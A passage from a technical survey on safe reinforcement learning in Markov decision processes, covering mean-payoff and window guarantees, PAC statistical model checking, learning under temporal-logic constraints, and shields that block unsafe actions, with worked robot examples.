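An agent with unlimited memory can also raise its average by using a losing component. In an example by Bruyère and colleagues, the worst-case threshold is −1.5 and a safe component gives a reward of −1 per step. A risky component gives 4 with probability 0.9 or −4 with probability 0.1 on every second step. Its average is 1.6, but a run of constant losses has a mean payoff of −2, which is below the threshold. A finite-memory agent has to leave the risky component eventually, so its average is −1.

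With unlimited memory, the agent can record its exact running total and leave only when this falls to zero or below. It loses the first bet with probability 0.1. If it wins, the chance that its total ever returns to zero is 1/9. The probability of ever leaving is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, and the average is 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.08. (The 1/9 that Bruyère and colleagues give as the probability of leaving is correct only for an agent that has already won once.) An agent whose counter has a fixed maximum cannot do the same, because it cannot distinguish between totals above that maximum. With probability one, it will eventually have a losing streak long enough to use up the largest reserve it can record.

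### Guarantees that allow exceptions

A designer who can accept bad runs of probability zero may ask for an almost-sure guarantee instead. In the component with the bold and careful actions, the agent can then always play bold, because bold gives a mean payoff of 3 with probability one. In general, a component is usable if its best average meets the threshold, so the designer doesn't need to solve games. Gaba and Guha cite earlier work showing that this variant can be solved in polynomial time for mean payoff. The same is true if the threshold has to hold only with a given probability.

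With the same rewards as before, a stricter guarantee lowers the warehouse robot's average. Because a crash yields no reward, the robot can never cross if its mean payoff must be at least 0.5 almost surely, and its average is then 1. If the mean payoff only has to reach 0.5 with probability 0.95, the robot can accept a 5% risk of crashing, which allows the average of 1.85 calculated earlier.

A guarantee of this second kind may require random choices. In an example by Gaba and Guha, an agent can stay where it is and earn 1 per step, or gamble once. The gamble leads to 9 per step with probability 0.4 and to −1 per step with probability 0.6, for an average of 3. The agent should avoid a negative result with probability at least 0.5 and average at least 2. Neither choice alone meets both requirements, because staying averages only 1 and gambling avoids a negative result with probability only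 0.4. If the agent stays with probability q and otherwise gambles, it avoids a negative result with probability 0.4 + 0.6q and averages 3 − 2q. Any q from 1/6 to 1/2 therefore meets both requirements.

### Averages over a sliding window

With K = 40, an unlucky agent can lose 3 on each of 40 consecutive steps. Window mean payoff, the sliding average from the power-plant example, limits how long the agent may take to recover. For a window length ℓ, the value of a run is the largest λ such that, from some point on, every step begins a stretch of at most ℓ steps whose average reward is at least λ.

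This definition makes the bold action useless. If the agent keeps returning to it, then with probability one, infinitely many losses will be followed by ℓ − 1 steps without a win. The average over such a window is at most 1 − 4/ℓ, which comes from one loss followed by careful steps. Playing careful forever gives 1, so the best expected value is 1, compared with almost 3 for ordinary mean payoff.

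Since alternating no longer helps, the agent needs to switch policies only once. It first travels towards promising states and then settles down to the best guarantee available where it is. Gaba and Guha turn this into an algorithm for a worst-case threshold of 0:

1. Discard the states from which the agent cannot surely secure a window value of at least 0.
2. For each remaining state s, compute the highest window value λ(s) that the agent can surely secure from there.
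3. Give the agent an extra action in s that stays there with reward λ(s), and change all other rewards to −1.
4. Maximise the expected mean payoff.

The −1 rewards make the agent eventually stop travelling, and the extra action represents settling in s. For a fixed window length ℓ, the algorithm runs in polynomial time if ℓ is at most the number of states, as is typical. If the window can have any length, as long as it stays bounded along each run, the problem is in both NP and coNP. Unlimited memory gives no advantage here, although it does for ordinary mean payoff.

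The agent may still be unable to achieve the best average exactly. In one example, it can reach a component worth 2 only through a random attempt that can fail any number of times, and giving up is worth 0. It cannot keep trying forever, because a run in which every attempt fails would violate the worst-case threshold. It can instead try up to N times before giving up, and a large enough N brings its average as close to 2 as desired.

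*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* replaces the expectation with a second, higher threshold that the agent should meet with probability one, or with probability at least 1 − ε for any chosen ε > 0. These two conditions are equivalent for window mean payoff in an MDP without a sure requirement, but the paper shows that they can differ when there is one. In its example, the agent must surely secure a window value of 1 and should also try to reach a state worth 5. Each failed attempt leaves a window with an average below 1. To reach the better state with probability one, the agent would have to keep trying without limit, and a run in which every attempt failed would violate the sure requirement. If it stops after N failed attempts, it meets the sure requirement, and a large enough N brings the probability of reaching the better state as close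 to one as desired. If failed attempts did not produce bad windows, the agent could keep trying and meet both requirements.

Both problems can be solved in polynomial time for fixed windows, but they differ in how much memory a policy needs. In a model with n states and window length ℓ, a policy that meets the higher threshold with probability one needs at most on the order of nℓ memory states. If the agent has to count attempts, some models require on the order of (1 − ε)/pⁿ memory states, where p is the smallest positive transition probability. For n = 10 and p = 0.1, this is about ten billion.

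### Sure specifications and optimal values

The sure requirement can also be a logical specification, such as an LTL formula. A common form is a parity condition, which gives each state a number and accepts a run if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) combines a sure parity condition with several targets, each of which the agent should reach with a given probability.

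They illustrate the problem with a game show in which a contestant can win a bike, a surfboard or both. The contestant chooses one of two pairs of dice, each with a red and a green die. The red die of the first pair gives another roll with probability 1/2, the bike with probability 1/3 and both prizes with probability 1/6. A contestant who rolled it until it gave a prize would win the bike with probability 1 and the surfboard with probability 1/3. But the show is live, so the contestant has to fix a maximum number of red rolls in advance. Once those rolls are used up, only the green die is left, and in this pair it always gives the surfboard. With at most N red rolls, the probability of winning the bike is 1 − 2^(−N), which is always below 1.

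Other optimal combinations are attainable. The green die of the second pair gives the bike, the surfboard or both with probability 1/3 each, so a single roll wins each prize with probability 2/3. No policy can raise one of these probabilities without lowering the other. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler prove that the sure condition never excludes combinations strictly below the optimal boundary if the agent can surely satisfy the condition from every state, can reach some target with probability one, and never leaves a target after reaching it. The condition excludes only some of the combinations on the boundary. The problem reduces to parity games if every probability must strictly exceed its threshold, but their algorithm takes exponential time if a probability may also equal its threshold.

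*Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) studies the same difficulty in stochastic games. An agent with a deterministic, finite-memory policy has to satisfy a hard specification on every run and should satisfy a second one with the highest possible probability. In the paper's example, the agent can repeatedly ask the opponent for a chance to succeed, but the hard specification forbids asking forever. If the opponent always tosses a fair coin, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−N). The optimal value is therefore 1, but no finite-memory policy attains it. If the opponent instead always lets the agent succeed, the optimal value is again 1, and a single attempt attains it. The optimal value alone therefore doesn't determine whether an optimal policy exists.

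Yamauchi and Tei determine how hard three different questions are when both specifications are lists of rules of the form "if the agent visits E infinitely often, it must also visit F infinitely often":

- Whether some policy achieves a given probability is coNP-complete.
- Whether some policy attains the optimal value, when nobody has supplied that value, is complete for P^NP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with repeated calls to a solver for NP problems.
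- Computing the exact optimal value is complete for FP^NP, the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or other output.

Asking for a specific target is thus easier than asking for the best possible policy, unless NP = coNP. A specific target can also be enough in practice. Against the coin-tossing opponent, ten attempts give a probability of success above 0.999.

Yamauchi and Tei prove that a single finite-memory policy can be optimal from every starting state for which an optimal finite-memory policy exists. In a game with n states, this policy needs at most 2^O(n log(n+1)) × Q(1 + log R) memory states, where R is a common denominator of the rewards and Q is the product, over all states where chance decides, of the common denominators of the probabilities there. Ten such states with probabilities in hundredths can make Q as large as 10²⁰. For any fixed number of states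 from six upwards, some games need memory that grows in proportion to Q(1 + log R), so specifying the probabilities more precisely can make an optimal policy much larger.

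## Guarantees when the probabilities are unknown

The bounds so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. For a real robot, an engineer usually has to estimate them from samples, which may be unrepresentative. Statistical model checking therefore aims for a weaker "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, the computed value is within ε of the true one.

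### From samples to a bound on risk

Suppose the warehouse robot crosses the aisle 1,000 times in a test and crashes 100 times. For n samples with an observed frequency p̂, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With δ = 0.01, the crash probability lies between about 0.0485 and 0.1515 at 99% confidence.

A policy that crosses with probability x then has a risk of at most 0.1515x. To keep the risk at or below 0.05, the robot can cross with probability at most 0.33. It could cross with probability 0.5 if the engineer knew the crash probability was exactly 0.1.

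The 99% applies to the test, and the 0.05 applies to the robot's later run. If the test result is wrong, which happens with probability at most 0.01, the risk may exceed 0.05. Before the test begins, the chance that the robot will crash in the later run is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06.

In a larger model, the program computes an interval for every transition probability. The result is an interval MDP, a simple kind of robust MDP. Bellman updates give an upper bound on the risk when they use the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow, and a lower bound when they use the least harmful ones.

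All the intervals have to be correct at once, so the program divides δ among them. With 10,000 transitions and a total error of 0.01, each interval may fail with probability 10⁻⁶. Only the logarithm of the error enters the formula, so an interval of the same width needs about 2.7 times as many samples as it would with an error of 0.01.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, so it doesn't use the fact that each crossing has only two outcomes. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) recommend intervals designed for this case, such as the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end is the largest crash probability at which 100 or fewer crashes have a probability of at least δ/2, and its lower end is the smallest at which 100 or more do. For the test above, the interval runs from about 0.077 to 0.127, which lets the robot cross with probability 0.39.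 With Hoeffding's inequality, the engineer would need about 4,200 crossings to get an interval this narrow.

Using the model's structure also reduces the number of samples needed. An action with two outcomes needs only one estimate, because the probabilities add to one. When the aim is to reach a target, actions that stay inside an end component need no estimates, as long as the possible transitions are known. Together, these improvements reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100 in Meggendorfer and colleagues' experiments.

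### Exits that no sample has shown

Finding the end components from samples is much harder than estimating a probability. The robot's lowest possible risk jumps from 0 to 0.1 if "back" has even a tiny chance of causing a crash, and a thousand safe returns to the dock cannot rule out such a chance.

More samples do not help in general. Suppose an algorithm finishes within N uses of "back" with probability 0.99 when "back" is perfectly safe. If "back" instead has a crash probability smaller than 0.01/N, the algorithm will very probably receive the same data and return the same answer, although the correct answer has changed from 0 to 0.1. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) conclude that PAC guarantees for reaching a target in unlimited time are impossible in general without further information.

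Two kinds of information are enough. The program may know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. Or it may know a number p_min > 0 such that every possible transition has at least this probability. In the second case, an action with an unseen outcome would hide it for n tries with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. This is at most δ once

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, 688 tries are enough. For p_min = 10⁻⁶, the number is about 6.9 million.

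The guarantee depends on p_min being a correct lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose an engineer assumes 0.01, but "back" actually causes a crash with probability 10⁻⁴. The action then passes the test of 688 tries with probability 0.93. If it passes, the program declares the dock and aisle safe forever, although a robot that stays there will eventually crash with probability one. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, point out that p_min is often available for chemical reactions, whose rates have known bounds, and for models written in PRISM's language, where a program can read it from the text. It is harder to establish for rare hardware failures, because nobody may know how low their probabilities can be.

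A time limit removes the need for p_min. After 688 safe returns, the engineer can say with 99.9% confidence that "back" causes a crash with probability below 0.01. Using it five times therefore carries a crash risk below 0.05, but the same data give no useful bound on the risk of using it forever.

### PAC model checking for MDPs and games

Brázdil and colleagues proved that upper and lower bounds with a PAC guarantee are possible for unlimited-time reachability, but their algorithm was of theoretical interest only. For one model with 272 states, it would need about 10³³⁸ steps before it changed a single bound. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues was the first practical one for MDPs and the first of any kind for stochastic games. It repeats these steps:

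1. Simulate a number of runs from the initial state, choosing actions that look best according to the current bounds, and count the outcomes of every action. End a run when it reaches the target or a region that has passed the p_min test for end components.
2. Reserve part of the permitted error for this round: δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, and so on. The parts add up to δ. Divide the round's share among all transitions seen so far, allowing for up to 1/p_min outcomes per action.
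3. Compute a lower estimate of each transition's probability with Hoeffding's inequality.
4. Run interval iteration on the part of the model seen so far, deflating only those end components that have passed the test.
5. Stop if the bounds at the initial state are close enough.

The lower estimates in step 3 add up to less than one. The lower bound counts the missing probability as failure, and the upper bound counts it as success. For example, suppose that an action has led to the target once and to a dead end four times. With a permitted error of 0.1, the lower estimate for the dead end is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the upper bound on success falls from 1 to 0.68 after only five samples. If the program is given the number of outcomes for each action, then once it has observed them all, it can assign the missing probability to the worst outcome for the lower bound and to the best for the upper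 bound. It also no longer needs the statistical test for end components.

Ashok and colleagues tried both versions on 16 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes for each run. When the program knew the number of outcomes, the gap between the bounds shrank below 0.01 on 15 of them. When it knew only p_min, the gap shrank below 0.1 on six, and on five the program learned nothing. Some of the results were:

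| Model | States | Gap, number of outcomes known | Gap, only p_min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0 | 0.026 |
| mdsm, property 1 (game) | 62,245 | 0.096 | 1 |

Knowing the model's structure matters more here than its size. The program visited less than a tenth of the states on rabin-3, but on wlan-0 it visited all of them and still could not rule out exits it had not seen.

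The algorithm can return its current bounds at any time, and they are correct with probability at least 1 − δ. But two requirements limit its use on a physical system. It must be able to visit unsafe states while it samples, so it is better suited to a simulator than to a real warehouse. In a game, it must also choose the opponent's actions during sampling, or at least rely on the opponent to try them all. If the opponent held back its best action until later, the estimates would be unreliable.

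### Looking at the data more than once

A 99% confidence interval has at most a 1% chance of being wrong if the engineer fixes the number of samples in advance. Most algorithms instead keep sampling until the bounds are close enough, and each check of the bounds adds another chance of error. Kueffner and colleagues prove that if a program uses standard intervals with the full error probability δ at every check, then for some transition probabilities one of the intervals will eventually miss the true value with probability one. They found this mistake in most earlier work on MDPs, which invalidates that work's correctness proofs.

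The 2019 algorithm avoids the mistake by halving the permitted error each round, but this is wasteful. Suppose a program checks after every 100 new samples of an action. By the i-th check it has 100i samples and a permitted error of δ/2ⁱ, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√((i ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(200i)).

This margin stays above √(ln 2/200), or about 0.059, however large i becomes. Reducing the permitted error more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/i², lets the margin shrink to zero.

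Kueffner and colleagues go further and use confidence sequences, which are intervals that are all correct at once, for every number of samples, with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to construct them is to imagine a gambler who bets against each candidate value q for the crash probability. The gambler starts with 1 and predicts a crash probability u before each crossing. After a crash, the gambler's money is multiplied by u/q, and after a safe crossing by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If q is the true value, the expected multiplier is

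q × u/q + (1 − q) × (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1,

so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality then says that the money ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The program can therefore discard every q against which the gambler has won more than 1/δ, and can do so at any time.

If q = 0.5 and a gambler always predicts 0.1, each safe crossing multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Eight safe crossings in a row multiply it by about 110, enough to reject q = 0.5 at 99% confidence. The actual method bases its predictions on earlier samples, and they improve over time.

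The same test works for all the outcomes of an action together, so the program does not have to divide the error among them. Because the intervals are valid after every sample, the program can also update its bounds as it goes instead of working in rounds. The resulting tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

### What an agent can learn about temporal logic

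Reaching a target is the simplest long-run objective. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) covers omega-regular objectives, a class that includes every LTL formula. It uses a stricter definition of PAC learning, which also limits the number of samples to a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the model.

By this definition, even "stay in the initial state forever" is impossible to learn. Suppose one action always keeps the agent there and another makes it leave with probability p. An agent that always takes the second action will eventually fail, but telling the two actions apart takes about 1/p tries. Making p smaller increases this number without changing ε, δ or the size of the model. The difficulty disappears with a time limit or discounted rewards, because a very small p then has very little effect on the value.

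Perez and colleagues therefore add a quantity that does depend on p. Under a fixed policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set again and again. The policy's ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps in which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state of some such set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest recurrence time over all deterministic memoryless policies. In the example, T is about 3,000 when p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05.

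Their algorithm, ω-PAC, takes T as an input. It treats every action it has tried fewer than k times as a sure way to meet the objective, computes the best policy for this optimistic model, and follows it for T steps. Either the policy is already good or it is likely to try an insufficiently tested action. The algorithm stops when it has tried every action k times in all the states that its policy can reach within T steps. For |S| states and |A| actions, the proof uses

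k = ⌈ln(2|S||A|/δ) × (|S|T/ε)² / 2⌉,

and the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

In one experiment, an agent on a small grid had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. With 12 states, 4 actions, T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a k of about 71 million. The program took 40 minutes and guaranteed only that the policy was within 0.3 of the best, though every policy it found was optimal. In a second experiment, much smaller values of k were usually enough.

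A designer who does not know T can bound it using p_min, but the bound can be enormous:

T ≤ 2|S| × ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the grid, with 0.2 as the smallest probability, it gives about 22 billion instead of 19. ω-PAC is also unsuitable for training in a dangerous place, because its optimism makes the agent seek out the actions whose effects it does not know.

### Learning in the limit

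Without T or p_min, an agent can still improve towards the best policy, but it cannot tell when it is close. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gave the first correct model-free method of this kind. A model-free agent learns how good its actions are without estimating transition probabilities.

They found that earlier methods, which took rewards directly from a Rabin automaton, could miss the best policy. An objective such as "visit the dock infinitely often" does not depend on how frequent the visits are. A policy that is certain to visit every ten steps is better than one with a 0.5 chance of visiting at every step and a 0.5 chance of never visiting, but the second has the higher average reward.

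The method uses an automaton that may make one nondeterministic choice and is deterministic from then on. The automaton accepts a run that takes certain transitions infinitely often. At each of these accepting transitions, the run ends in success with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. A run that would take infinitely many accepting transitions therefore ends in success with probability one, so the agent only has to learn to reach a target.

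The method assigns too high a success probability to runs that take a few accepting transitions and then no more. With ζ = 0.99, a run with ten accepting transitions gets a success probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, although it violates the objective. With ζ = 0.9999, this falls to 0.001. The computed value is correct only as ζ approaches 1, and how close ζ has to be depends on the unknown MDP.

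Le, Wagner and colleagues proved that learning in the limit is always possible for omega-regular objectives, which had been an open question. Their algorithm translates the objective into average rewards with a finite memory, then solves a series of discounted-reward problems with increasing accuracy and discount factors that approach 1. The policies converge to an optimal one without requiring p_min to be known. But a safety case needs a statement about the agent's current policy, and convergence in the limit does not provide one.

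### Learning without breaking a rule

The PAC algorithms above may violate the specification while they learn. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) considers an agent that has a single infinite run and must satisfy a parity condition on it. The agent knows p_min and which transitions are possible, but has to learn the probabilities and rewards. Inside a single end component, it can always return to any state and try again, so early mistakes need not reduce its long-run average reward.

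How well the agent can do depends on the condition and on its memory:

| Parity condition | Memory | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
| None | Unlimited | The best, with probability one |
| Holds almost surely | Finite | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |
| Holds surely | Unlimited | Within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − γ |

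In the last two rows, "the best" means the best expected value among policies that meet the condition. The designer can choose any positive ε and γ, and Křetínský and colleagues give examples in which no stronger guarantee is possible.

With finite memory, the agent has to stop learning at some point, and the samples it has collected by then may be unrepresentative. With unlimited memory and no parity condition, it can alternate between exploring and using what it has learned, making both phases progressively longer. Its estimates keep improving, and it uses them for long enough in each phase to make up for the reward lost while exploring.

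An example similar to theirs shows why a sure condition needs more memory. A robot can rest at home for a low reward or go out for a higher one. Each trip leads to a dusty area or a cleaning station, with probability 1/2 each, and then home again. If the robot enters the dusty area infinitely often, it must also visit the cleaning station infinitely often.

The robot can go out forever if this only has to hold almost surely, but if it has to hold surely, the robot needs a plan for the run in which every trip leads to dust. It can make a series of 11 trips, then a series of 12, then 13, and so on, and rest at home forever if any series includes no cleaning. Every run then meets the condition. The probability that the robot ever gives up is at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + … = 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. If all the series had the same length, the robot would eventually give up with probability one. The robot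 does not have to know that the probability is 1/2, because it can use p_min to choose the length of each series.

If the objective rules out some parts of the end component in the long run, the agent must eventually stop exploring and commit to one part. It then has to accept a small chance of choosing badly, even with unlimited memory.

In a model with several end components, the guarantee applies to whichever maximal end component the run settles in. It doesn't cover the choice of which one to enter, and the agent may have left the best one with no way to return. Learning can also be slow. The bound on the exploration time grows exponentially with the number of states, because random exploration can take exponentially long to reach some of them.

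The rule "never enter an unsafe state" is easier to combine with learning. Křetínský and colleagues note that a program only needs to know which transitions are possible to remove, before training starts, every action that might lead to a violation. The agent can then explore the remaining actions with an ordinary learning algorithm.

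## Shields: blocking unsafe actions during training and use

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions, both during training and in later use. The designer computes the shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment, without using the agent's rewards or learning algorithm. The same shield can therefore protect any agent that acts in that environment.

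### The classical shield

The classical shield comes from Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They model the environment as a two-player game without probabilities, so the shield has to keep the agent out of unsafe states whatever the opponent does. Koenighofer and colleagues describe how to compute it:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Find every unmarked state in which each available action might lead to a dangerous state, and mark it as dangerous too.
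3. Repeat step 2 until it finds no more states.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly those actions that cannot lead to a dangerous state.

This takes time proportional to the size of the model. For the warehouse robot, step 1 marks "crash". The aisle stays unmarked because the robot can always go back to the dock, so the shield blocks "cross" and permits "back". If "back" also had a tiny chance of causing a crash, step 2 would mark the aisle and then the dock, and no shield could protect the robot.

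A shield often has to act long before a violation. In an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3.

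The model can leave out everything that has no effect on safety. In another experiment, an agent learned to drive a car around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

### Why the classical shield is safe and fully permissive

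Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. Permitted actions lead only to unmarked states, so a run that starts in an unmarked state never enters a marked one. Since all unsafe states are marked, the run avoids every unsafe state. This guarantee is sure and holds for every agent.

The shield also leaves every risk-free policy unchanged, because such a policy never takes a blocked action. If the shield blocks an action, that action might lead to a dangerous state. From there, whatever the agent does, some possible outcome leads to a state that the algorithm marked in an earlier round, and so on until the agent reaches an unsafe state. In an MDP, such a finite series of outcomes has a positive probability, so any policy that takes the blocked action has a positive risk.

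Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action would be risky in at least one environment that fits the model. If the model is imprecise and includes outcomes that never occur in reality, the shield may therefore block harmless actions.

### Filtering choices or correcting them

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

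With a pre-shield, the agent makes every decision itself and learns which of the safe actions is best. The learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of safe actions, and Koenighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that can. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has already finished training.

But corrections can distort what the agent learns. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes "cross" and the post-shield makes it go back. If the algorithm assigns the resulting reward to "cross", the robot may learn to prefer an action it never takes. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. The algorithm can also penalise the proposed action, but this does not ensure that the trained agent will stop proposing it, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

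A post-shield can interfere less if the agent ranks several actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues tested this on a robot in a grid world with a moving opponent. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents with pre-shields, which filter out unsafe actions before the agent chooses, outperformed agents with post-shields, which correct unsafe choices. However, the experiments added the post-shield only after training, so it had to override unsafe habits the agents had already learned. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training with a shield helps than that filtering works better than correcting.

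Algorithms that are guaranteed to find an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP keep that guarantee with either type of shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This holds only if the shield's rules stay fixed and the agent can observe any memory the shield uses.

### Comparing actions by their risk

The classical shield blocks every action with a positive risk, however small. This can make an agent useless if all the productive actions are slightly risky, and some environments contain no risk-free policy at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. They define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. For a chosen strictness c between 0 and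 1, the shield permits action a in state s if

c × risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s.

The shield permits every action when c = 0, actions with up to twice the lowest risk when c = 0.5, and only the safest actions when c = 1.

Jansen and colleagues tested this shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They left the dots out of the safety model, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹², and calculated each risk over only the next ten steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the shield raised the win rate only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

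Koenighofer and colleagues instead use a fixed limit ε and permit an action if its risk over a given number of steps is at most ε. They trained a drone to deliver packages between buildings in gusty wind, with a horizon of 20 steps. Agents with limits of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield or with a limit of zero. The zero limit forced the drone to fly all the way around a building.

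### Why checking each action does not limit the total risk

Both kinds of shield check actions one at a time, on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. But an agent that takes a risk now may take another at the next step.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be pictured as a robot driving through three corridors. In each of the first two, the robot can drive slowly without risk or quickly with a crash probability of 0.1. In the third, the crash probability is always 0.1, so the lowest possible total risk is 0.1. Driving quickly in the first corridor and slowly in the second raises the total risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

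A shield with c = 0.5 permits any risk up to 0.2, so it lets the robot drive quickly in the first corridor. It also permits driving quickly in the second corridor, where the lowest risk is again 0.1 and the risk of driving quickly is again 0.19. Driving quickly in both gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With 20 corridors before the last one, the same shield would permit a total risk of 0.89, although the lowest possible risk would still be 0.1.

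A fixed limit has the same weakness. In an example by Koenighofer and colleagues, an agent can take an action with a risk of 0.1 at each of four steps, and its total risk must not exceed 0.1. The shield permits the action every time because the agent could avoid all risk afterwards. The total risk can therefore reach 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They suggest that a shield could assume the worst later behaviour instead of the best. This would give a guarantee, but the agent might reach a state where the shield permits no action.

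A shield generally needs memory to enforce a limit on total risk. If the robot's risk of crashing must not exceed 0.2, it may drive quickly in either of the first two corridors but not in both. The shield therefore has to block driving quickly in the second corridor if the robot did so in the first, even though it got through unharmed. The limit applies to the probability of a crash as calculated at the start, so it includes risks the robot has already taken without crashing.

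### No shield can always be both safe and fully permissive

Even with unlimited memory, a shield cannot always be both safe and fully permissive, as the classical shield is. Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if every agent that uses it meets the risk threshold, and fully permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the threshold. They prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both properties.

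Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a robot starts in a hall, then reaches a left or a right junction with probability 1/2 each. At either junction, it can brake, which is safe, or accelerate, which always causes a crash. The five states are the hall, the two junctions, "safe" and "crash".

A robot that accelerates at both junctions has a risk of 1, so a safe shield has to intervene at one or both of them. Suppose it intervenes at the left junction. A second robot that accelerates on the left but brakes on the right has a risk of exactly 0.5, so a fully permissive shield must not change any of its actions. But at the left junction, the shield receives the same history and proposed action from both robots, so it has to intervene for the second robot too, which changes a safe policy. The same argument applies if the shield intervenes on the right.

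Changing the probabilities in the hall adapts the example to other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.2, the robot could reach each of the two junctions with probability 0.1, crash immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise be safe. Accelerating at one junction then gives a risk of 0.2, which is acceptable, but accelerating at both gives 0.3, which is above the threshold.

The risk of a policy depends on everything it might do, but a shield observes only one run at a time. When the robot is at the left junction, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. This problem does not arise with a threshold of zero, because a single risky action violates that threshold. The theorem also allows shields to have both properties in particular MDPs.

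### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can keep one of the two properties by making an assumption about the parts of the policy it cannot observe. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would behave as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken in the current run and permits a choice as long as

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) × (R(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)) ≤ δ − V(s₀).

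Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and Pr(hₖ) is its probability given the choices made so far. V(s) is the lowest possible risk from state s, and δ is the threshold. R(s, d) is the risk if the agent makes choice d, which may be random, and then acts as safely as possible. When a choice would break the limit, the shield restricts the agent to its safest actions.

This shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, but it is not safe. At either junction, accelerating adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is within the limit of 0.5. The shield therefore lets the robot accelerate at both junctions, which gives a total risk of 1.

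The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the greatest possible risk everywhere else. It adds up how much the agent's choices have reduced the worst-case risk and permits a risky choice only when the reduction is large enough to meet the threshold. This makes it safe but less permissive. At the junctions, it blocks accelerating on both sides, leaving the robot with a risk of 0 although the threshold allows 0.5.

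In the corridor example with a threshold of 0.2, suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to drive quickly in the first corridor:

- The optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The coin toss raises the lowest possible risk from 0.1 to 0.145, so it uses up 0.045 and the shield permits it.
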